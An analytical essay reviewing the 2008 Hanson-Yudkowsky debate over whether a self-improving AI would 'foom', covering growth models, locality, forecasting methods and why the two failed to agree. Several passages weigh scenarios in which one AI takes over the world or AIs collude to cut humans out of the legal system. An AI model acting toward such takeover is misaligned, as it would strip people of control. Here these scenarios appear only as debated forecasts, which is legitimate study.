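As t approaches C, the quantity inside the logarithm approaches zero and y goes to infinity. The speed of the computers is 1/(C − t). If it starts at 1, then C is also 1, and the speed reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the last. Similarly, if the chips improve in steps and the first doubling takes eighteen months, the next takes nine, the next four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years.

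Yudkowsky used this model to show that engineers running on computers would gain far more from faster chips than engineers who only use them. If the software engineers received chips from six doublings in the future, they would progress 64 times faster in calendar time. If Intel's real engineers received computers from ten years in the future, he guessed that the doubling time might fall from eighteen months to seventeen. He did not offer the model as a forecast. Physics limits how fast anything can compute, and the model covers only faster minds, which he found much less interesting than smarter ones.

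Hanson replied in the comments that the model was extremely stark and left out items that even the simplest standard growth models usually include. He also thought Yudkowsky was using "recursion" in two ways. If it means accelerating growth, he argued, we don't yet know that self-improving AI would be recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, many such loops don't produce accelerating growth.

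The mathematics supports Hanson on this point. If the right-hand side of the equation is y instead of eʸ, growth is exponential. If it is the square root of y, y grows only as t²/4. All three equations describe a system whose output speeds its own growth. The infinity in Yudkowsky's version comes from assuming that each extra year of experienced research keeps multiplying computer speed by the same factor, so the argument for foom depends on evidence about the returns to research.

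Yudkowsky accepted that many self-improving systems would soon stop improving. For example, a compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, can speed itself up once and then has nothing more to gain. But he argued that a system that improves itself should either level off or improve explosively, and that steady progress at a human pace would need an unlikely balance between the two.

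He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. A reaction grows if k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1. At a k of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. The team reached 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggested asking how many further improvements each improvement to an AI leads to. He admitted that the comparison was inexact, since an AI must find a new improvement every time. Even with a k above 1, an AI could improve slowly, because the speed of growth depends on how far above 1 k is and how long each step takes.

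### Hanson's case

Hanson began with the history of growth. In his reading, populations and later the world economy had grown at steady exponential rates, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted about three jumps: the arrival of humans some two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago. He sometimes added a fourth, much earlier jump, the arrival of animal brains.

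Hanson estimated from the timing and size of these jumps that another was likely within a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as before. He therefore expected growth fast enough to surprise nearly everyone, but spread across the whole economy.

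The mathematician Olle Häggström, who read the debate when it came out as a book, was not convinced by Hanson's forecast. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), he objects as a statistician that the data set is too small and that Hanson explains too little about why the regularity should persist. This weakens Hanson's particular numbers more than his general point that jumps are rare.

Hanson also argued that growth is usually steady because dozens of factors develop together in a real economy. Many of them speed each other up, but others, such as diminishing returns, hold them back, and the result is usually exponential growth. An equation can go to infinity if it includes only two factors that help each other and leaves out the rest. For a real foom, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than everything working against it.

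Hanson illustrated the point with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

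The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart saw what the most powerful invention of his century could do earlier than almost anyone, and he led a skilled team for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

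Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved Engelbart's project. In *Friendly Teams*, he wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He thought it would have made little difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. He saw little reason to expect a small group of AIs, or a single one, to take over the world when a small group with such a head start had got nowhere near doing so.

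Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He thought Engelbart's inventions did help people do research, but only a little, like a bond that pays too little interest to buy many more bonds. In the comments, he wrote that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips".

Häggström tested this answer with the word processor example. If writing takes up 2% of research and development, even a perfect word processor could speed up research by only about 2%. If 90% of the work happens inside an AI's mind, the same calculation allows at most a tenfold gain, because the remaining 10% becomes the bottleneck. A foom would require the AI to speed up that part as well, for instance by finding ways to run experiments or obtain parts faster. Häggström thought an AI might do this, but was not sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered Hanson.

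Hanson's other main argument was that innovations leak to competitors. *Friendliness Factors* lists what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads grow when past wins make future wins easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and they shrink when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need each other's products. The first living things seem to have eliminated every rival form of life, but the pioneers of farming and industry did not get nearly so far ahead. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

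Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was how quickly a competitor's output adds to its capacity to produce more. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

### Architecture and content

In *Wrapping Up*, published on 7 December, Hanson concluded that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether the growth would happen inside one project or spread across a whole industry. He could easily picture the whole AI sector growing very fast, but found it much harder to picture one project leaving all the others behind.

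Locality depended in turn on what makes an AI better. Hanson called the most important and least modular features of a system its *architecture*, and its many small, separable features its *content*. In a mind, architecture includes the general way it learns and reasons, while content includes facts, concepts, skills and habits of attention. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and their makers follow common standards, then a gain made in one place can soon be sold or copied elsewhere. If they improve mainly through architecture, a small team with a few deep insights could get far ahead of everyone else.

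Hanson estimated how much architecture would have to contribute. If there were twenty deep insights, and each made a system twice as effective and gave it just enough extra ability to find the next, the total gain would be 2²⁰, or a factor of about a million. Hanson thought this "nowhere near enough" for one system to take over the world, so there would have to be many more insights, or much more powerful ones. He had worked in AI research, where he had seen people endlessly rearrange a few old architectural ideas in systems that had too little content. He asked what evidence there was for a dense sequence of powerful insights.

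Yudkowsky answered by comparing AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised libraries of recipes and probably thought that making gold was just very difficult. The work became much easier once chemists understood what they were doing. He believed that many AI researchers were likewise trying to build intelligence without understanding it. Hanson replied that some systems really are a mass of details, and that anyone relying on future insights should ask how often such insights had come in the past.

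Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about the Cyc project, whose staff had spent decades entering everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, hoping to give it common sense. In his post *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson admired the project for taking content seriously and for trying to create a shared store of it, which academic researchers had little incentive to do. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

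They also disagreed about whether AIs could trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard, because two AIs with different designs seeing an apple for the first time would form different concepts of it, and their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He pointed out that AI programmers in 2008 rarely imported knowledge from other programs, because it was easier to let a new program relearn everything.

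Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that most technologies start out this way, with inventors trying a great variety of designs, including steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. Later a few standards win, and people who stick to odd ones are marginalized. He added that commercial software already did much more than academic AI to match standards. He called it "pure fantasy" to suppose that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence.

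Yudkowsky suggested that a human baby might be an example of raw data entering the right architecture. Hanson said that a baby also inherits a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky thought an AI could start with much less built in and learn the rest, while Hanson thought it would have to inherit large parts of what humans had already accumulated.

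Neither man had direct evidence, because nobody had built a general AI. Yudkowsky was generalising from research prototypes and Hanson from commercial products, and neither could know which of these a mature AI industry would resemble.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether humans would be safe if Hanson was right about locality, a dispute that agreement about foom would not have settled. Yudkowsky thought they would not be, because a large group of AIs might keep pace with one another, leave humanity far behind, and then agree to cut humans out of the legal system. Hanson thought the AIs would be reluctant to do this because they would rely on the same laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves.

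### Which past cases count

Hanson and Yudkowsky's arguments about AI reflected an underlying disagreement about how to reason about something so new. The *outside view* is a forecast based on similar past cases, while the *inside view* is based on a model of how the case at hand works.

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky argued that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they understood each part precisely. Someone planning an ordinary project should instead ask how long similar projects took, since people are too optimistic about their own plans. But when the underlying causes change, he thought, the past record is no longer a reliable guide, and all anyone can do is take what he called the *weak* inside view, which means thinking about the causes and drawing rough conclusions where the evidence is lopsided.

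Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law. People had extrapolated it for decades, but the progress had come from human engineers, whose brains all ran at the same speed. He was confident that progress would speed up if minds a million times faster took over the work, though he would not say by how much.

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface patterns and deep causes. He wrote in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that every way of thinking about an object leaves out some details, and that which details are useful depends on the purpose. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to judge how hard it will hit, but its colour and texture to judge how it will look on a wall. Hanson wanted to use the abstractions of economists who study growth and innovation, because thousands of specialists had tested them on many cases over decades. Yudkowsky relied on ideas about "optimization" that he had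 largely worked out himself and that few others had tried.

Yudkowsky replied that somebody has to decide which cases belong together, and that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category came very close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Yudkowsky's own list of comparable events contained the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, and nobody could have predicted the origin of life from any earlier trend. He also doubted that economists' models would hold for other kinds of minds, because all their experience was with human beings.

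Hanson tried to settle the matter with data. He read Yudkowsky as predicting that the largest increases in growth came with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. But in Hanson's own figures, the increases that came with humans, farming and industry were similar in size. He also didn't think writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought industry had come from networks of specialists, not from a scientific way of thinking, which had appeared many times before without much effect.

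Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his theory and that he had not had farming in mind. He was interested in how fast a process finds better designs, and this need not show up as growth. For example, wolves that hunt 20% better but use 10% more energy may replace the older kind and leave fewer wolves in total. Hanson answered that if past improvements of this sort had no relation to past jumps in growth, it was hard to see why a future one should cause a jump.

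Hanson's reply identifies a real weakness in Yudkowsky's position, since a theory that makes no clear predictions about the historical record cannot draw much support from it. Yudkowsky answered that he needed less support because he was asking a cruder question. He wanted to know only whether self-improvement would fall within the narrow range that gives a smooth takeoff, not how long each doubling would take. The distinction is fair, but his defence holds only if the range really is narrow.

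Häggström described Hanson's approach as inductive and Yudkowsky's as deductive. Hanson looked for a trend and extended it, while Yudkowsky combined mechanisms and deduced what they would do. Häggström leaned somewhat towards Yudkowsky but did not claim to know who was right.

### How much, and how fast

In *What Core Argument?*, posted on 10 December, Hanson took Yudkowsky to be saying that one AI could go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week. He estimated that this meant growth by a factor of more than 10²⁰. That is about sixty-six doublings, which Hanson rounded to sixty, or one every two and a half hours. He said hardly any AI researcher or growth economist would expect anything like it.

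He explained in the comments that the figure measured a system's total capacity to do things, something like economic output. He reasoned that the world had on the order of ten billion people, so an AI able to take over had to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and it would presumably start out far less capable than one person.

Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected people to spend some number of years bringing the AI to the critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. More growth would follow.

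This correction bears on Hanson's earlier sum, in which twenty doublings gave a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude. Hanson thought that far too little, but it is the top of the range Yudkowsky gave for the stretch between the critical point and nanotechnology. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Hanson was counting something like economic output and Yudkowsky did not define his unit. Even so, they disagreed about how many insights a foom required partly because they disagreed about how far the AI had to get by insight alone.

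The next day, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky also loosened the claim about speed. He said that his core argument did not require a foom to take only a week, and would hold just as well if it took two years. He still expected any foom to be faster than people could follow. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he considered this a narrow range among all the speeds at which a foom might happen. That reasoning treats the speed almost as a random draw from an enormous scale. It seems less persuasive for a project that starts at a human pace, with human programmers and human-built chips.

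Yudkowsky allowed that a foom could take two years, and Hanson had not ruled out growth that fast for the world as a whole. At the slow end of his forecast for the next era, the economy would double every month, growing about seventeen-million-fold in two years. Their main remaining disagreement was whether a single project could keep growth on that scale to itself.

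## How did Yudkowsky explain the failure to agree?

Yudkowsky wrote three posts between 6 and 10 December 2008, while the debate was still going on, about why two people who accepted Aumann's theorem might fail to agree. By then both men had made most of their arguments, and neither had persuaded the other.

### Hidden reasons

In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky starts with a complaint he often heard, that nobody should believe him about superintelligence because he had no PhD. He doubted that this was the real reason, since the same people didn't raise it when he talked about human rationality. He thought they rejected the idea at once because it sounded like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and looked for a justification only when asked. He used *true rejection* to mean whatever caused a person to reject an idea, which may not be the best argument they can give afterwards.

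Yudkowsky's evidence was that meeting critics' stated objections usually changes nothing. Critics told Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, to supply technical details and get a PhD. Drexler spent six years doing both, and Yudkowsky never heard of any of those critics changing their minds. In the version that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he adds that his own institute had the same experience. It took on a programming project when people complained that it wrote no code, and it made a professor its director of research when they complained about credentials. Neither step did much for its reputation, but support from famous people such as the investor Peter Thiel did.

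Yudkowsky thought something similar could happen between two people who were trying hard to be rational. If they still disagreed after a first exchange, they should expect the true sources of the disagreement to be hard to communicate or hard to expose. Otherwise they would probably have settled it at their first meeting. He gave nine examples:

- uncommon but well-supported scientific or mathematical knowledge
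- long *inferential distances*, meaning many steps of argument between what the listener already accepts and the conclusion
- intuitions that are hard to put into words, perhaps because they come from a particular mental picture
- the outlook of a profession, which may have good reason for it
- patterns someone has learned to recognise from experience
- sheer habits of thought
- an emotional commitment to a particular outcome
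- fear of seeing a past mistake disproved
- deep self-deception, for the sake of pride or some other personal benefit

This explains well why people fail to persuade each other, but Aumann's theorem doesn't require persuasion. Two Bayesians who announce only their probabilities still end up agreeing. If Hanson's estimate came from an economist's trained sense of how growth works, Yudkowsky could have given that sense some weight even though he couldn't share it, and Hanson could have done the same for Yudkowsky's intuitions about minds. Ignoring the other person's hidden reason is justified only if you suspect it is a bad one, such as pride. But it may be hard to tell from outside whether someone has a good reason they can't express or is deceiving themselves.

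Yudkowsky suggested that both people should ask themselves whether the reason they are giving is their true rejection. They may also ask each other whether that rejection comes from some intuition or professional outlook, but should leave the more embarrassing possibilities to the other person's conscience. He had seen conversations get worse very fast once people began psychoanalysing each other in public.

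Hanson replied that there need not be a single true objection, because many factors can add up to an estimate. Whether Yudkowsky had a PhD and what people with PhDs said about his claims could both be relevant. This explains the Drexler story more simply. Someone who doubts an idea for ten small reasons won't change their mind much when one is removed, even if they gave that reason honestly.

### Closed boxes and vetted models

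Yudkowsky applied the idea to Hanson and himself on 8 December, in *True Sources of Disagreement*. He thought each of them had to look for his own hidden reasons for disagreeing, because another person's are so hard to see. On a walk the day before, he had worn himself out trying to work out how much of the problem of building an AI comes down to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He wanted either to understand why he believed what he did or to doubt it enough to reconsider it.

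Yudkowsky didn't say what he had concluded. Hanson assumed the rest of the post was the answer and found it no help. It dwelt on how badly evolution had designed the brain and how small a part of the range of possible minds humans occupy. Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Yudkowsky answered that the passages Hanson quoted had nothing to do with the question and were simply what he had been thinking about that day. On 11 December he did state his view, that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly deep insights. The point mattered a great deal to the dispute, but he gave little argument for it and admitted that he had hardly addressed it on the blog.

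On 8 December, Yudkowsky offered a guess about how he and Hanson differed. He said that Hanson's forecasts were full of "little black boxes", artificial minds that behaved like people but were more numerous and cheaper to make, train and run. Yudkowsky wanted to look inside the boxes and ask what happens when someone makes a mind faster, larger or different in design. He argued that these changes have very different effects from adding more minds. For example, ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

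He thought this way of modelling the future reflected the outlook of economists, which was one of the respectable items on his list. He also said his own approach was limited because he seldom thought about more than one box at a time. But he had tried to take Hanson's view into account, and eventually it seemed to him that it simply couldn't be right. The origins of life and human intelligence had each transformed the world, and he could not make himself believe that much bigger changes in the size, speed and design of minds would fail to do so again.

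Hanson objected that this misdescribed him. He had explicitly discussed communities of faster emulations, and Yudkowsky had said Hanson forecast an economic doubling time of six months, far longer than Hanson had guessed. Yudkowsky had taken the figure from one of Hanson's papers, and he corrected it. Hanson added that any model used to forecast world trends must leave out detail. Most people complain that economists' models include too little human detail, so he asked what excess human detail Yudkowsky thought they had kept. The question was fair, because a model with few assumptions about human nature is more likely to apply to other minds. But having few such assumptions doesn't show that the model still works when the speed and design of those minds keep changing.

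Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson's stated objection was his true one. Hanson had called Yudkowsky's abstractions "unvetted", meaning that not enough people had tested them on enough cases. Yudkowsky compared his own toy model, in which chip engineers run on the chips they make, with Hanson's paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Both were new kinds of model, both described situations nobody had observed, and most economists would probably reject the conclusions of both. He thought that someone who ignored the conclusions and judged only how well past experience supported the mathematics would call it a tie at best for Hanson. He therefore asked whether Hanson applied the same standard to both, or demanded more proof of Yudkowsky's conclusions because he disliked them for some other reason. The objection also left Yudkowsky with little to say, because his whole argument was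 about minds unlike any that people had encountered.

Hanson answered that most readers of the blog couldn't judge which model was better vetted, and that specialists in economic growth were best placed to do so. He had also given more detailed reasons for finding Yudkowsky's model unsatisfactory. Yudkowsky did not object to those reasons, but he found it hard to accept an appeal to the specialists' authority. He wanted to know which parts of the models they considered vetted, and on what evidence.

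They then looked for a referee. Yudkowsky suggested the economist James Miller, who had written a guest post for the debate. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and proposed Garrett Jones, a colleague at George Mason who specialised in intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones, since he himself avoided citing an AI researcher whose opinions he might have influenced. Hanson said that Jones had seen and liked his growth paper but that they had never talked about Yudkowsky's concepts, and offered to forward Jones's reply to one of Yudkowsky's posts. The exchange in the book stops there. Their search was close to Finney's suggestion that a third person whom both sides trust could bring them together. It shows how hard such a person is to find, because almost anyone who knew enough about growth to judge the question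 would share Hanson's professional outlook.

Yudkowsky suspected that strong feelings were involved too. He wanted to build what he called *Friendly AI*, an AI whose goals would stay good for humanity however much it improved itself. By his account, Hanson had described this project as "total war" and its result as "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky thought Hanson must be picturing a very different outcome from the one he had in mind. He accepted that people could suspect him of a similar emotional resistance to Hanson's future, in which AIs with all sorts of motives do most of the work and the existing legal system protects humans.

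On 11 December Yudkowsky considered three explanations for Hanson's "God" remark. Hanson might have a different idea of what people would want on reflection, or might expect the project to go wrong. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that Hanson hadn't read his posts all the way through. Hanson's reply suggests he understood the proposal well. He described an AI that would follow a process for weighing what many people want. He granted that this might be a better ideal than most, but thought it was still somebody's ideal.

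### Discounting each other's evidence

In *The Mechanics of Disagreement*, posted on 10 December, Yudkowsky returned to the mathematics. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and you and another person have independent evidence about how it landed. You say there is an 80% chance of heads, which is odds of 4:1. Since a fair coin starts at 1:1, your evidence must favour heads by 4:1. The other person hears this and answers 25%, or 1:3.

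If the other person gave your evidence its full weight, their own evidence must have been 1:12, because 4/1 × 1/12 = 1/3. You should then accept their answer of 25%, which ends the disagreement. Yudkowsky stressed that you treat the other person's answer as evidence because you think their mind processes evidence correctly, not out of charity.

But the other person may not think the same of you. Perhaps your arguments first seemed worth 40:1, and you cut this to 4:1 to allow for your own irrationality. The other person thinks you should have cut it further, and counts your evidence as only 2:1. Their answer is still 25%, so their own evidence must have been 1:6. If you know all this and think the extra cut was unjustified, you should combine their 1:6 with your 4:1, which gives 4:6, or 40%.

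| | Your evidence counted at 4:1 | Your evidence counted at 2:1 |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's answer | 1:3 (25%) | 1:3 (25%) |
| What their own evidence must have been | 1:12 | 1:6 |
| Your answer after combining it with your 4:1 | 1:3 (25%) | 2:3 (40%) |

Yudkowsky gives the final answer as 57%, which doesn't follow from his figures. He describes combining the other person's 1:6 with the reduced value of 2:1 to get odds of 2:6. Those odds equal a probability of 25%, which is what the other person said, so no disagreement would be left to explain. A probability of 57% would need odds of about 4:3.

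The corrected example still supports his point. You have worked out exactly what the other person saw, and they know what you claim to have seen, yet you say 40% and they say 25%. Your odds are twice theirs because you count your evidence for twice as much as they do. The remaining disagreement is therefore entirely about how well you reason. Hanson's theorem about Bayesian wannabes had similarly turned a disagreement about the world into one about who makes worse errors.

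The model also gives a rough idea of how much distrust the real dispute required. In odds terms, Hanson's estimate of the chance of foom differed from the one he attributed to Yudkowsky by a factor of at least 11. If they had the same prior and each discounted the other's evidence by the same factor, that factor would have to be at least 3.3, since 3.3 × 3.3 is about 11. Each would then treat evidence the other valued at 10:1 as worth about 3:1, which is a substantial but believable discount for a respected colleague.

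Yudkowsky warned against treating disagreement as a negotiation in which each side makes a concession. He saw three ways to move a rationalist towards your view. You could show that you have all their evidence and have already taken it into account, that your estimate already gives their opinions full weight, or that you can judge their reliability better than they can themselves.

The last of these is the hardest, because you can see your own thinking from the inside and the other person can't, but you also have more motive to overrate it. If the two of you argue about which fact matters more, you are soon arguing about who has wrongly corrected for whose bias. Yudkowsky thought this was the main reason aspiring rationalists fail to agree in practice. In theory they can settle everything by discussing how far to trust each other, but he found that the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis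 and noise", so they spend most of their time on the subject itself. This fairly describes his debate with Hanson, which had dozens of posts about chimpanzees, chips and companies and only a few about whose judgement deserved more trust.

### Three excuses

Yudkowsky ended the post with three reasons that someone might give for continuing to disagree:

- The other person's arguments are clearly flawed. No amount of trust in someone should make you believe that rocks fall upwards.
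- The other person is clearly not taking your arguments into account, while you have understood theirs.
- The other person clearly trusts their own judgement too much, while you discount your own beliefs as well as theirs.

Yudkowsky was uneasy about providing them, and pointed out that creationists use all three to justify disagreeing with scientists. He had included the word "clearly" for that reason. He wrote that if the fault isn't obvious even to outside onlookers, perhaps you shouldn't be confident that it lies with the other person.

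Yudkowsky's own case does poorly on this test. Two days earlier he had said that something in Hanson's picture of the future couldn't be right, and the next day he said that Hanson probably hadn't read his posts through. These are versions of the first two excuses, but neither fault was obvious to outsiders, and even a sympathetic reader like Häggström was unsure who was right.

Hanson found a logical gap in the list. If he knew that Yudkowsky would persist only when one of the three conditions clearly held, he could infer from Yudkowsky's persistence that his own arguments were flawed, that he wasn't listening or that he was overconfident, and he should back down. A disagreement can therefore last only if the other person doesn't believe that you follow this rule, and Yudkowsky needed to add that condition to the list.

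Yudkowsky had described this problem himself several months earlier, in a follow-up to *The Rhythm of Disagreement*. He asked whether Hanson really trusted that Yudkowsky would dare to disagree only if Hanson were wrong. Yudkowsky couldn't be sure, so he trusted Hanson's persistence less, which in turn gave Hanson less reason to trust Yudkowsky's. When deciding whether to defer to someone, Yudkowsky normally asked only how likely they were to know something he didn't. He had never seen a case where working out what each person believed about the other's rationality would have helped.

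This post is also the source for a report in RationalWiki, a sceptical online encyclopedia, whose entry on *Aumann's agreement theorem* states that Yudkowsky said he wouldn't agree to try to reach an Aumann agreement with Hanson. He actually wrote something milder, calling it an interesting experiment but saying he could not commit to entering a room with Hanson and staying until they had the same opinion about the singularity. Under that commitment, if they exchanged all their reasons and Hanson still thought Yudkowsky was wrong, Yudkowsky would have to agree or else differ in a direction that Hanson couldn't predict. He trusted Hanson, but not that much, and he thought he wouldn't believe the promise himself even if he made it.

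In the same post, Yudkowsky described the only time he had seen anyone use a method inspired by Aumann in real life. He and Bostrom had shared a taxi and found an extra $20 in the money collected for the fare. Each thought it probably belonged to the other. Bostrom put the chance that it was his own at 15% and Yudkowsky put his at 20%, so they split the money in that ratio, with $8.57 going to Bostrom and $11.43 to Yudkowsky. They trusted each other's honesty, and neither had a theory to defend.

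### Modesty and the audience

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2017 with a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, about when people should expect to do better than experts and institutions. In it he attacks *modest epistemology*, the view that because you are fallible, you should give little weight to your own reasoning when others disagree. He builds on his earlier case against the modesty argument, and this time tries to state the rule he is rejecting.

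Yudkowsky described a rule, which he called Rule M, for everyone who believes that their way of forming beliefs is better than average. Some of these people rely on scripture and others on Bayes' rule. Under Rule M, each should assume that they are as fallible as the average member of the group and ignore whatever sets them apart. By the same reasoning, if a third of the moments in which people think they are awake occur in dreams, you should now believe there is a one in three chance that you are asleep. Yudkowsky objected that probability theory requires us to use all our evidence. Someone who knows Bayes' rule and has practised avoiding common biases should estimate their accuracy given those facts, even though a crank could claim something similar.

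Yudkowsky also applied his old question, "Is that your true rejection?", to his own rejection of modesty. He wrote that his real reason was that he had seen neither a sensible formal theory behind it nor modest people achieving more than everyone else.

The argument against Rule M is strong, but it does little to explain the disagreement with Hanson. In 2006 Hanson had asked only that people have some evidence, beyond a feeling of being right, that they are less prone to error. Knowledge of Bayes' rule and of the research on bias might count as such evidence against a stranger or a crank, but it gave Yudkowsky no advantage over Hanson, who also knew both subjects. LessWrong's *Modest Epistemology* says that their different attitudes to modesty played a role in the foom debate. That seems right, but it explains Yudkowsky's willingness to disagree with experts in general better than his willingness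 to disagree with Hanson.

The book describes a disagreement closer to this one, between Yudkowsky and his colleague Anna Salamon, over how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back. Yudkowsky wanted to write a careful script for local groups to follow, and Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise. She understood his reasons, and he still thought he was more likely to be right. The script took about two months and failed miserably. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of two people was thinking more clearly, and that the conditions for something like Cowen and Hanson's version of the agreement theorem held between them. After that, he was hesitant to disagree with her.

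Yudkowsky wrote that he extended a similar courtesy to Bostrom, but he did not mention extending it to Hanson. His practice was to agree with people once experience had shown him that their judgement could be better than his even when he expected otherwise. This is a sensible way to learn whom to trust, but it depends on clear results. The sunk-cost script failed within months, whereas a forecast about superintelligence might take decades to test.

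In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky gave a different account of what had gone wrong. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early work had relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his most powerful argument against Hanson's objections. He had missed the possibility that those objections could fail sooner, for the more mundane reason that existing methods would improve rapidly with much more computing power.

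Yudkowsky said his "ur-failure", the original mistake behind the others, was letting himself be influenced by an audience that was "nodding along very seriously to Robin's arguments". As a result, he had thought about how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the readers, but not enough about how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction. He said that if he had been arguing with somebody who expected faster progress than he did, he might have paid attention to that possibility instead.

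The agreement norm suggests that Yudkowsky should have given Hanson's opinion more weight, but he thought he had given too much weight to the people who agreed with Hanson. He was recalling the debate thirteen years later, and his account is fairly flattering, since the mistake he admits to is taking his critics too seriously. But part of his explanation doesn't depend on who was right. Rational agreement can fall outside the range of the opening opinions, and two people who spend months attacking and defending those opinions may not consider anything outside that range.

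Ngo was not fully satisfied with Yudkowsky's position that his arguments about self-improvement had been correct but were about the wrong subject, because other things happened first. Ngo answered that those arguments had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would come along to make them less relevant, and that this premise made a correct argument incorrect. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and said there was a lesson in stating such premises out loud.

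## How did Hanson explain the failure to agree?

Hanson ended *Wrapping Up*, his post of 7 December 2008, by asking what Yudkowsky knew that other people didn't, if he was as much of an outlier as he seemed on the priority of friendly AI. He asked why Yudkowsky couldn't tell anyone what his clues were if they were so revolutionary, and what else could explain his confidence if he had none.

### Counting the other experts

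With these questions Hanson applied the agreement norm to everyone with an informed opinion, not just to the two debaters. This changes how far each debater should move. A simple average can serve as a crude stand-in for the agreement that Bayesians would reach. If Hanson puts the chance of foom at 1% and Yudkowsky puts it at 10%, their average is 5.5%, so each moves by 4.5 points. If eight equally well-informed specialists also say 1%, the average of all ten is 1.9%, so Yudkowsky has to come down by 8.1 points, while Hanson goes up by only 0.9.

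Hanson had stated the rule behind this in March 2008 in *Reject Random Beliefs*, a post in *Our Thinking*, an online collection of his writing. He argued that people who want true beliefs should accept the average belief on a topic unless they have a better than average reason to think whatever made them differ is better informed. Having specific reasons for a belief isn't enough, since almost everyone has them.

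Hanson's example came from a study of 30,000 Virginia twins, which attributed 41% of the variation in opinions about property taxes to genes. Suppose your support for these taxes is 90 on a scale where the average is 50. Hanson suggested that you move to about 81 to remove the genetic share of the difference, unless you have a good reason to think your genes make your views on taxes more accurate than other people's. Your distance from the average then falls from 40 to 31. Variance is measured in squared distance, which falls by about 40%.

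Yudkowsky had offered one answer to "why can't he tell us?" the day before, in his list of reasons that are hard to communicate. Hanson also cited no survey of the experts he appealed to, and specialists who have never examined an argument add little evidence about whether it is sound. As Yudkowsky pointed out, most economists would probably have rejected Hanson's own forecast, so the appeal counted against him too.

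### A flattering story

Hanson hinted at another explanation for Yudkowsky's confidence. He wrote that the foom scenario seemed "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", because it would make people who produce deep insights more valuable than they have ever been.

Two days later, in *Two Visions of Heritage*, Hanson took up Yudkowsky's suggestion to look deeper for the core of their disagreement. He described his own view as a dry account in which impersonal competition shapes what individuals can do and what they value. He thought Yudkowsky's view was a grand saga in which the wisdom of a few heroes decides between absolute good and evil. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't represent his views "even poorly". In a later post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky guessed that Hanson played up the drama because Hanson considered drama a main source of bias. Yudkowsky said the story he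 told himself was about a problem so hard that every idea you have for solving it is wrong.

Hanson had warned readers about this kind of explanation six months earlier, in June. *In bias, meta is max* (Hanson, 2008) quoted a review in *Science* which found that people tend to exaggerate the effect of bias on others' judgements while denying its effect on their own. Hanson concluded that learning about bias can make this worse, because it gives people more ways to explain why their opponents are wrong.

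### Near and far

Hanson gave a more even-handed account in January 2009, in *Disagreement Is Near-Far Bias*. He based it on work by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who found that people think about nearby things in detail and distant things abstractly. Something can be distant in time, in space or socially, or because it seems unlikely.

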